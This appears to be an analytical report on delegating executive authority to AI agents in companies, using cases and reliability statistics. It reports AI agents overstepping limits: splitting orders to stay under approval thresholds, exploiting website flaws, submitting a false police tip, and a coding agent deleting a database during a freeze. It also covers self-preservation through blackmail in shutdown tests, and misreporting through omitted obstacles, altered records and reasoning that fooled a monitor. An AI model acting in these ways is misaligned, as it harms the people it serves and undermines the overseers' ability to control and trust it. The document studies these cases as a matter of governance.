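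The software that keeps the total should pass the second order to a manager rather than cancel it. If four teams do need laptops, the manager can approve the whole $16,000 and perhaps ask for a discount on all 16.

If nothing stops the orders, the company will probably have to pay. A supplier who knew about the $5,000 limit might have trouble explaining why four orders for the same laptops on one afternoon raised no suspicion. But a supplier who did not know about the limit can show four valid mandates, which would be strong evidence against the company that signed them.

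None of these checks would catch a single order for four laptops that nobody needs, at $1,000 each when another shop sells them for $700. The order is under every limit, it goes to an approved supplier, and the signature proves that the AI had permission to place it.

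## Acting beyond what was allowed: Anthropic's 2026 review of its own agents

An AI buyer that splits one large order into four small ones may only be trying to finish its task. Anthropic found its own models doing something similar on real websites, including some that belong to American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken. Each has a fairly close counterpart in a company.

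| What Claude did | What an AI executive might do |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on someone else's server by exploiting a software flaw | Read a competitor's unpublished prices through a fault in its website |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | File a complaint with a regulator that nobody at the company had approved |
| Reached data that required an access token or a fee | Open the payroll with a colleague's login |
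| Got around the limits of its own web tool | Split an order to stay below an approval limit |

### Obstacles and restrictions

Most of these actions were what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Companies usually like managers to be persistent, for example by finding a supplier's new phone number when the old one is out of date. But a fee or a login exists because somebody decided to restrict access, and a manager who gets around it overrules that person. An AI executive would have to tell these situations apart many times a day. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models takes the strict view that a model should fail the task rather than work around the rules.

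Anthropic does not say how often Claude oversteps. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. (A transcript is the full record of a model's work on a task.)

In a security test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in office work is probably far lower, because the model's task in the test was to break into something, and the test ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking.

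An AI executive that takes 1,000 actions a day would overstep its authority every ten days on average, even if it did so in only one of every 10,000 actions.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House, which Anthropic had briefed, directed AI firms to secure their systems.

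The suspension was sensible, and it was workable for a laboratory because most tests can wait. If a company's AI executive dealt with suppliers, customers and banks online, a similar suspension would force the company to stop trading or hand the work to people who may have forgotten how to do it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is much better than discovering the action later in a transcript. But the monitor looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, which are easier to recognise than a contract the company should not sign.

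### Eighty-one days

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was taking a test that required it to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It came to a site that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Claude filled in the form for one of the cases and wrote "I may have information regarding this case", although it had none, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

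The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

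Persistence does not explain this case well, since Haiku does not seem to have been working around anything. Its task was to do something on whatever page came up, and it treated a murder inquiry as a suitable place to practise. A human tester would not need a rule against sending false tips to the police. Authority matrices also leave a great deal to common sense, so a board would not think to include such a rule.

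The tip did little harm because it ended up as spam. An executive's mistake would often do more harm if it went unnoticed for 81 days. Suppose that on 18 July an AI executive at a large listed company had added a fictitious sale to the accounts for the quarter ending in June. The quarterly report would have been due in early August, so the human chief executive would have certified the false figure about two months before anyone found it. If the AI had instead wrongly dismissed a worker, that person would have gone 81 days without pay.

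Later decisions also build on earlier ones. If in July the AI invents a supplier's promise of low prices, the company may base its autumn prices on it and sign up customers. If the invention is discovered in October, the company has to renegotiate with those customers and find another supplier. At one overstep every ten days, the AI would have overstepped about eight times before anyone discovered the first.

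In September, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. It had found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute would need about 77 working years to read them all. A company whose AI executive works on anything like this scale will have to leave most of the checking to other AI systems, so it needs to know how easily one model can mislead another.

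### Trusting the agent's own account

Anthropic at first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by Claude. Someone had misconfigured the test environment, and Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In September the company changed its mind and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

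The researchers went back to points midway through the Mythos 5 incident, made it clearer that the systems were real, and let the model continue from there. It acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", because the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing.

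Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incident. The kind that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour.

A board that relies on an AI executive's quarterly report without checking it against bank statements or customer complaints could be misled in much the same way as the monitor was.

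An AI can also mislead a board by leaving things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a board asks an AI to compare three companies it might buy, and one company's accounts are missing. The AI may rank that company last only because its accounts are missing, and if it doesn't mention this, the directors would have no way to tell.

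OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models can report obstacles when asked. But a company that uses the models through other software may have to write its own instructions, and an AI may not keep following them. Claudius went back to offering discounts within days of promising to stop. It would be safer to have ordinary software attach a list of the files the AI tried and failed to open.

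The best-known business incident of this kind happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent was not to change anything. It deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried and was able to restore it.

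Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate the database its agent works on from the one customers use. It also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Coding agents have become far more capable since then, but the separation would have protected Lemkin's data even from the 2025 agent, because it didn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction in a chat, as the freeze did.

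### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers much larger dangers. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that their developers did not intend. Its main claims are that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that Anthropic has probably not overlooked any severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm if it had. However, if a model had a severe, undetected flaw that affected all its behaviour, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

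Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

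The reviewers had reasons to doubt the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

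If a company is safe because its AI is too weak to do much damage, every upgrade makes it less safe, and greater capability is the usual reason for giving an AI more authority. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

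A low risk of catastrophe gives a company little reassurance, because a model that could not sabotage an AI laboratory undetected could still sign a lease that ruins the company financially.

### Giving up the job

A board must also be able to replace its AI executive without the AI resisting. In 2025 Anthropic tested for such resistance by giving Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that the company might shut the model down and that an executive was having an affair. In one run, the model threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that such blackmail and other misconduct occurred in as many as 96 percent of the tested scenarios, and that models from other developers behaved similarly.

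Claude models since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no longer resort to blackmail in these tests. This is progress, but the scenario is now famous, so newer models may recognise it, or they may have learned only that blackmail is wrong. Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip to the police, so passing this test is weak evidence of good judgement elsewhere.

In a follow-up, Anthropic looked at less dramatic ways for a model to pursue its own aims against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. The failures it describes include altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act on the model's behalf. These would do more than blackmail to help an AI executive stay in office, because boards rely partly on records and evaluations when deciding whether to replace an executive. The AI should therefore not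 keep its own performance figures or help to test its successor.

Boards may not want complete obedience either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude alerted the leadership, and a fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and told it to stop. Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Many directors would be grateful to a human officer who did the same, as long as they learned of the problem before the press did. A company should decide in advance whom its AI may contact when the AI disagrees with its boss.

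### Human executives overstep too

Human executives also exceed their authority, and some have done far more damage than anything in Anthropic's October report. Dennis Kozlowski, the chief executive of the conglomerate Tyco, went to prison in 2005 partly for taking bonuses that the board had not approved. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, evaded its trading limits for months, and the bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed out his positions in 2008.

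Companies are slow to catch people, too. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a typical fraud by an employee or manager lasts 12 months before anyone detects it. That is more than four times as long as Anthropic took to find and report the false tip. A company should compare an AI with the managers it could actually hire, who, unlike the AI, could benefit personally from an unapproved bonus.

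But a manager who cheats for a year makes far fewer decisions than an AI could in the same time. Colleagues may also notice the cheating. In the fraud examiners' survey, tips exposed 43 percent of cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees. An AI that works mainly with other software has few colleagues to become suspicious. And while Kozlowski could take money only from Tyco, a flaw in a widely used model can affect thousands of companies at once.

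Dismissing an AI is quicker and cheaper than dismissing a person, because there is no notice period or severance pay. But fear of dismissal also protects companies by making people behave better, whereas in the 2025 tests the prospect of replacement made the models behave worse. A company that replaces an AI manager with another copy of the same model has also, in effect, rehired the manager it dismissed.

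Even from people, lawsuits recover less than one might expect. A French court ordered Kerviel to repay the full €4.9 billion, but another later reduced this to €1 million. With an AI, the company would have to sue the supplier, and software contracts usually cap what the supplier owes, often at about a year's fees. A company that pays $50,000 a year for its AI executive and loses $2 million could then recover at most 2.5 percent of the loss.

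A bad reputation would hurt the supplier rather than the model, and only if many people heard about the failure. Anthropic did change its testing and training after widely publicized incidents.

After an incident, models have one advantage over people. A company can put the same model in the same situation again, change one fact and see whether it still oversteps, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The supplier can then train on the results to improve every future copy. In a replica of one of the break-in tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The customer usually cannot retrain the model. It can only change the instructions, take away some of the AI's tools or switch to another model, and these steps come too late to prevent the first loss.

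## How far a track record can justify wider authority

Companies often raise a human manager's spending limit after a few good years, and several researchers propose doing the same for AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving an agent standing permission for routine, reversible tasks once its reputation score passes a threshold, and revoking it immediately if the score suddenly drops. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes moving an agent between six levels of authority using a score of 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk. Nobody has calibrated those weights against real outcomes, and the paper doesn't list what an agent may do at each level.

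### A weight that moves with the evidence

Dixon offers a much more detailed version. At each decision, the company has a recommendation from the AI and another from a reference process, which is a method it has already validated, such as an established investment model. It then acts on a weighted average of the two:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

Here α is the AI's share of authority, not the α in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the AI would put 80 percent of a fund in shares, the reference allocation is 40 percent, and α is 0.25, the fund puts 50 percent in shares.

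To choose α, the company keeps a running estimate of conditions it cannot observe directly. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance of a calm market and a 30 percent chance of a slump. The AI's new evidence puts these at 20 and 80 percent. Using Bayes' rule, the company multiplies the two sets of numbers and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent, which gives 37 percent for calm and 63 percent for a slump.

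Dixon then calculates a "Belief-at-Risk", which is H × (1 + D) × C. H measures how uncertain the company is, from 0 to 1. D measures how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it should expect given those beliefs. If a slump would cost 10 and a calm market would cost nothing, the evidence in this example raises Belief-at-Risk from about 2.6 to about 7.4.

The company chooses the α with the highest expected return after penalties, taking later decisions into account. One penalty is α times Belief-at-Risk, so delegating the same authority carries a larger penalty when the situation is less clear. Others are for ordinary risk, departures from the reference and intervention. The AI's stated confidence has no effect unless the evidence also changes, which protects the company from an agent that only sounds confident.

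If the company becomes certain that a slump is coming, H is zero and so is Belief-at-Risk, however large the expected loss. Only the separate penalty for ordinary risk can then account for that loss.

Dixon simulated 500 investment histories for each of four kinds of AI. The table shows average growth in percent per year.

| Kind of AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
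| Bad | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Fragile | 5.3 | −2.5 | 5.6 |
| Improving | 4.1 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Perfect | 4.7 | 8.9 | 6.1 |

Compared with trusting the AI completely, the policy lowers the average return by 2.8 points a year if the AI is perfect and raises it by 8.1 points if the AI is fragile. A company that knows its AI is one or the other would have to be about 74 percent sure it is perfect before complete trust gave the better average return.

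Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules, such as a fixed weight or a rule that trusts the AI whenever it reports high confidence. The policy got the best governance score in three of four settings, which is not surprising because that score penalises risky delegation much as the policy's own objective does. It only tied with the confidence rule on return relative to risk.

The tests on historical market data are less encouraging. With the most reliable version of the AI, the policy's ratio of return to risk was 0.39, compared with 1.56 for the AI alone. In another test, Dixon gradually improved the AI's evidence, and the policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, but the ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon counts this as support because the AI's authority rose with the quality of its evidence, and says the replay was not meant to find the best investment strategy. A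 board would still want to know why returns disappeared as the AI improved.

The method is also hard to apply outside finance. A company can give an AI's portfolio a quarter of the weight, but it has to either hire a candidate or not. For an acquisition, the only reference process is usually the judgement of the executives the AI would replace.

### When to stop checking

Most companies would do better to start with a simpler rule. Suppose a review costs c and always catches a mistake, while a mistake that nobody catches costs L. If the AI makes mistakes with probability p, skipping the review costs p × L on average. The company should therefore skip it when

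p × L < c

The break-even loss is c / p.

Factories have long used the same reasoning for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two examples from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit. Only 15 in 100,000 were faulty, and each faulty one cost $30 to fix later, so testing wasted almost $18 per television. A department store was right to check every transaction in one area, because a check cost $0.25 and one transaction in a thousand contained a mistake that cost $500.

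To apply the rule to an AI, a company needs an estimate of p. Before seeing any decisions, the company can treat every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely (a uniform prior). After k errors in n reviewed decisions, the expected error rate is (k + 1) / (n + 2). For 2 errors in 200 decisions, that is 3/202, or about 1.5 percent. If a review costs $30, the break-even loss is $2,020. The AI can act alone when a mistake would cost less than that, and a person reviews the rest.

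| Record | Expected error rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions yet | 50% | $60 |
| 0 errors in 200 | 0.5% | $6,060 |
| 2 errors in 200 | 1.5% | $2,020 |
| 3 errors in 201 | 2.0% | about $1,520 |
| 20 errors in 2,000 | 1.05% | $2,860 |

The rule can reduce the AI's authority as well as increase it, since a third error on the next decision would lower the limit by about $500. Ten times as many decisions with the same share of errors would raise the limit only from $2,020 to $2,860, and no number of further decisions at that error rate would raise it above $3,000. The limit can go much higher only if the AI becomes more accurate or reviews become more expensive.

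In this rule, loss means the damage a mistake does, which may have little to do with the amount on an invoice. If a supplier takes back a mistaken $5,000 order, the company may lose only the delivery fee.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they catch only half of the AI's errors, each review is worth half as much, and the formula doubles the limit. But missed errors would be a poor reason to give an AI more authority. In that case, the 200 reviewed decisions probably contained about four errors rather than the two they found, so the company should improve its reviews before raising the limit.

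Even below the limit, the company has to keep checking some decisions, or it won't notice if the AI gets worse. Suppose it reviews one in 20 decisions at random, and the AI's error rate rises to 10 percent. On average, the AI will make 200 decisions, about 20 of them wrong, before a review finds the first error. Deming's rule assumes a stable process for the same reason. In 1985 the quality engineer Papadakis described several factories that had hoped to improve their processes enough to stop full inspection but had to continue it indefinitely.

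The break-even rule also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to losing $2,000 for certain, though a small company might not survive the larger loss. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) addresses this by letting an agent act alone only if its action is likely enough to meet all of the company's requirements, with a higher threshold for actions with more severe consequences. A company might require 99 percent for a $1,000 order and 99.9 percent for a $100,000 contract. It would then need to know whether its AI gets at least 999 out of 1,000 decisions about such contracts right.

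### Three hundred years of good decisions

Suppose an AI has made n independent decisions without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that record would be (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Showing that an AI fails less than once in 1,000 decisions takes about 3,000 decisions without a failure. An agent that places 100 orders a day could reach that number in a month. A company that makes ten strategic decisions a year would need 300 years, or about 470 if one decision failed. After ten years without a failure, it could rule out only failure rates above 3 percent. At a 3 percent rate, the AI would have a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in the following year.

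*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same calculation for side effects that nobody had in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that a count of zero means little unless readers know how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. Andon Labs' records, for example, would have shown only six of an employee's 17 late arrivals.

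Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for software that controls aircraft and industrial plants. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system, the chance that it will run for a further time t after running without failure for a time T is

T / (T + t)

An AI executive that had completed one year without a failure would have a one in two chance of completing another, and a one in six chance of completing a five-year term without a failure.

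No human chief executive has made 3,000 strategic decisions without a failure, yet boards still appoint them, which is a good objection to demanding such a record from an AI. But a board judging a person can draw on long experience of other people. It knows roughly how executives fail, it can call former colleagues, and the candidate has money and a reputation to lose. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the board starts with a strong prior belief. They accept that experience with similar products can provide such a belief about software, but point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A board considering a model released three months ago has the same difficulty in judging how similar it is to earlier models.

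### When the past stops counting

These calculations assume that the next decision resembles the previous ones, and a model update can make that assumption false. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only way to be confident in the fix is to run the software for a long time again. If a supplier replaces its model every six months, a company that makes ten strategic decisions a year will have about five on record before it has to start counting again.

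Throwing away the whole record seems excessive, since a new version usually has a lot in common with the old one. The company could count each old decision as a quarter of a new one. The record of 2 errors in 200 decisions would then count as half an error in 50, and the limit would fall from $2,020 to $1,040 until new evidence came in. The quarter is a guess, which the company could improve by replaying old cases through the new model.

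A track record also no longer fully applies when the software around the model changes, for example when the same model gets a new memory system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people often credit the model for improvements that came from its tools, memory or checks, and recommends testing these separately.

A chain with 500 shops could collect 3,000 decisions in a day if each shop's AI decided the same six questions. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake on the same question. If the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, 500 answers to one question provide about as much evidence of the average error rate as ten independent answers. The 3,000 decisions would provide about as much evidence as 59 independent ones.

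Models from different suppliers often make similar errors, which limits how well they can check each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such agreement may partly reflect the questions, since any two forecasters will tend to fail on the hard ones. The correlations may therefore not be due entirely to shared training data, but whatever the cause, a model is less likely to catch another's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones.

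Suppliers and customers also react to the limits. If a dishonest supplier learns that nobody reviews orders under $2,020, it will send invoices for $1,990. The AI's record with honest suppliers is no evidence of how it would handle such invoices, and the larger the limit it earns, the more a supplier can gain by deceiving it. Random checks below the limit are a partial defence.

A strategy that loses money on average can still show a long run of profits. Suppose each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5 million and otherwise earns $1,000. The average result is a loss of about $4,000 per decision, yet there is a 61 percent chance that the first 500 decisions will all be profitable and earn a total of $500,000. If a board raised the AI's limit because of that record, the eventual loss would be larger.

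Slow results cause a different problem. If it takes three years to judge a strategic decision, a company that makes ten a year will have made 30 before it can judge the first. In those three years, it could easily widen the AI's authority several times on the basis of decisions that later go badly. It will also never learn how the proposals it rejected would have turned out.

### Practising in a simulator

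A simulator can produce 3,000 strategic decisions in an afternoon. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes using simulations to certify company agents, with more scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents that will have more autonomy. This principle is sensible, but the proposal lets engineers choose the number of scenarios and the pass mark, so a certificate's reliability depends on those choices.

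Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier argument after computers had become fast enough for very long simulated tests. The number of tests was by then less of an obstacle, and confidence depended instead on whether people could trust the test setup and its method for deciding which results were correct.

A company can simulate routine purchases fairly well, because it knows its own approval rules and can check whether a simulated order broke them. It can also invent thousands of forged invoices and see how many the AI pays. Simulating strategy is harder, because somebody has to program how a rival would respond to a price cut, which is much of what the company wanted the AI to work out. If the simulator includes only half the ways an acquisition can go wrong, 3,000 runs without a failure are evidence about only that half. Claude's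 best results at running simulated vending machines did not lead to a profit when it started real businesses.

Testing a model on real past decisions avoids having to invent a market, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found signs of this in its forecasting questions, where some predictions were suspiciously close to 0 or 100 percent. A company could instead use its own unpublished decisions, if it has enough of them.

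Simulation is therefore more useful for ruling an AI out than for justifying wide authority. An AI that pays forged invoices in a simulator shouldn't be given a real budget. Good simulated results, even 3,000 successful acquisitions, mainly show that the AI understands the simulator.

### Initiative and loss of control

Even a perfect record would not settle who should decide, because handing over authority changes how people behave. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who gives up the right to overrule her subordinate loses something only when both of them know what the projects are worth and they disagree. If nobody changed how hard they worked, her loss would be

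E × e × (1 − α) × B

where E and e are the chances that she and the subordinate are informed, α measures how well his choice suits her, and B is her profit from her own favourite project.

With a human subordinate, the gain in initiative can outweigh this loss. In the earlier example, E was 50 percent, e was 60 percent and α was 0.9, so the superior got 0.77 of B. If the subordinate raises e to 80 percent once he has the final say, and the superior relaxes and lets E fall to 40 percent, she gets 0.80 of B.

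Formal authority brings no such gain in initiative from an AI. In the earlier AI example, e was 95 percent and E was 10 percent, and handing over formal authority would lower the superior's payoff from about 0.87 of B to 0.86. On a project worth $10,000, she would lose $95, so she should hand over the decision only if this saves her attention worth more than that. This is close to the break-even rule for reviews. If she looks into so few decisions anyway, she could keep the formal right and seldom use it.

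Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation. The subordinate can start a project without approval. The superior can stop it later, but doing so causes some loss, so she steps in only when a lot is at stake. This works well for AI agents making decisions that are easy to reverse, such as buying a software subscription with a 30-day refund, but badly for acquisitions, which are hard to reverse.

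Companies tend to delegate purchasing, manufacturing and short-term investment to their divisions, but keep long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions at the centre. Those decisions affect the whole company, and the choice a division prefers may be bad for the rest of it. An AI that runs one division with a profit target would have much the same conflict of interest, so a good record within the division would not be a reason to let it negotiate with the union.

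*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models a company that chooses whether a person or an AI decides. The AI's choices may suit the company better, but a person who has lost the decision has less reason to find out what the options are worth. The company may therefore leave the person in charge even when the AI decides better. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, because a very reliable AI gives the person less reason to make an effort.

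Suppose a sales manager visits her customers and knows which of them are in trouble. She sets the right price 85 percent of the time, while an AI given her reports does so 90 percent of the time. If the company lets the AI set prices because of that record, she has less reason to make the visits. Without her reports, the AI is right only 80 percent of the time, so the company does better with her in charge.

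In the example, the AI achieved its 90 percent while someone else collected the information and caught its mistakes. Wider authority removes some of that help, so the track record will overstate how well the AI performs afterwards.

This argument is weaker where the AI can gather the information itself, such as supplier prices posted on a website. It is also unclear how large the effect is in real companies. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on people and AI at work and found only 14 with direct evidence on who should have the authority to decide. A company could measure the effect by letting the AI set prices in one region for a year, leaving managers in charge of prices in another, and comparing how many customers each group of managers still visits.

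## What the cases have in common, and an authority structure built from them

A track record can justify a higher limit on small, frequent decisions. A company also needs rules for decisions that are too rare to produce a track record or too serious to rely on one, and the cases suggest what those rules should be.

| Case | Decision right | Who held it formally | Who could reverse the decision | How errors came to light | Tests failed |
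|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius, Anthropic's shop | Stocking and pricing snacks | Claudius for prices, people for the actual purchases | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Customers and staff pointed them out | Competence at first, keeping within limits |
| Luna, Andon Labs' shop | Running the shop and advising on staff | Luna for stock, Andon Labs for staff | Andon Labs | Andon Labs' staff noticed | Competence, keeping within limits |
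| Uber's fraud software | Flagging drivers, and in effect closing accounts | Uber's risk team | The risk team, later a court | Drivers sued | Legal power, answerability |
| Fifteen AI-run start-ups | Choosing and running a business | The models, under Andon Labs' rules | Andon Labs, except for money already spent | Sales and bank balances | Competence |
| Skyfall's planned chief executive | Most of a small software company | Skyfall, as owner | Skyfall | No results yet | None tested yet |
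| SKAI, Samruk-Kazyna's board | One vote in eight | SKAI, though the law requires a human | The government can remove SKAI, but not undo its vote | Unknown, as the fund publishes no votes | Legal power |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Answering questions about fares | Air Canada | Air Canada, but too late for Moffatt | A customer claimed a refund | Competence, and the airline denied being answerable |
| Claude in Anthropic's tests | Carrying out tasks on websites | Anthropic, which had not approved these actions | Anthropic, only in part | Anthropic reviewed its records | Keeping within limits |

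Formal authority was a poor guide to who really decided. SKAI has a vote on the board of a state fund, but nothing published shows that its vote has ever changed a decision. Uber's fraud software had no formal authority, but the court found that it had in effect closed three drivers' accounts.

People found most of the errors, and many of those people had no duty to look for them. They were customers, drivers, and a colleague who happened to know the law on onion futures. A company can't count on such chance discoveries when its AI deals mostly with other software.

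Limits generally held when the AI had no means of breaking them. Claudius ignored instructions about discounts, but it had no tool for paying suppliers and never paid one. Human approval was less reliable. It kept Andon Labs from selling MacBooks at $5 each, but a free PlayStation still arrived at the Wall Street Journal even though a person was supposed to approve the order.

### Money, people and direction

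A bad purchase usually costs the company its own money and shows up within days. The company can therefore decide how much it is willing to lose in a week and have software enforce that limit. Prices need more care, because one bad price affects every sale until somebody corrects it.

A spending limit does little to control dismissals, because dismissing someone may cost the company almost nothing that day, while the worker loses an income. Once Luna had the whole file, it judged its employee about as a person would have, so competence wasn't the main obstacle. The worker needs a hearing with someone who can block the dismissal, and European law often requires one in effect.

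Neither a weekly cap nor a hearing helps much with strategic decisions. The board can't tell at the time whether a proposal is good, and the company makes too few of these decisions to learn the AI's error rate. The board can limit the damage by approving small trials first, but some decisions, such as a merger, can't be tried on a small scale.

### Microsoft's code and Nadella's insider risks

Microsoft has proposed rules for both the model and the systems around it. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown and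 must treat any breach of the code as a failure.

Treating every breach as a failure would change an agent's incentives. Vending-Bench scored its agents only on their bank balance, so lying about a $3.50 refund improved the result. If breaking a rule against lying made the whole year a failure, an agent would lose more by lying than the $3.50 it gained.

The draft also forbids models from expanding their own tasks or pursuing goals that no human gave them, according to *微软 AI 行为准则* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Businesses can configure the models, but neither businesses nor users can override certain safety limits, such as those on weapons and child safety.

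The rule against widening tasks suits an agent with a budget better than it suits an officer, who has to start work that nobody asked for. Luna waited too long to deal with an employee's lateness, and a model trained to stay strictly within its task might wait even longer. The board could partly avoid this by assigning broad duties, such as enforcing the attendance rules, but if a duty is very broad, the rule restricts little.

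Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to revise the code towards the end of the year and use it for models from 2027. Anthropic has had a written constitution for Claude for years, but Claude still sent a false murder tip to a Philadelphia website. A good code probably makes such actions rarer, but a company would be unwise to rely on it alone.

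Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat AI models as they treat powerful insiders, and rely as little as possible on the models' good behaviour. Even without malice, any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Nadella would "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", which means placing the controls on a model's access and actions outside the model. Computer security has followed a similar principle since the 1970s.

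Nadella also wants tamper-proof records that people can read, tests that include attacks and failures, and an authorised person who can stop a model mid-task. No model should verify its own work. Models can test one another, but he warns that using one opaque model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes". After a failure, the company should promptly tell the people affected and share what went wrong.

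In Sydney in November, Nadella said that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Neely (2026) adds in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that companies already keep a register of who may sign for what, but that most have none for AI.

Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice. The cases still support it, but his essay doesn't specify which decisions an AI should make or how much it may spend.

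### A matrix for an AI operations chief

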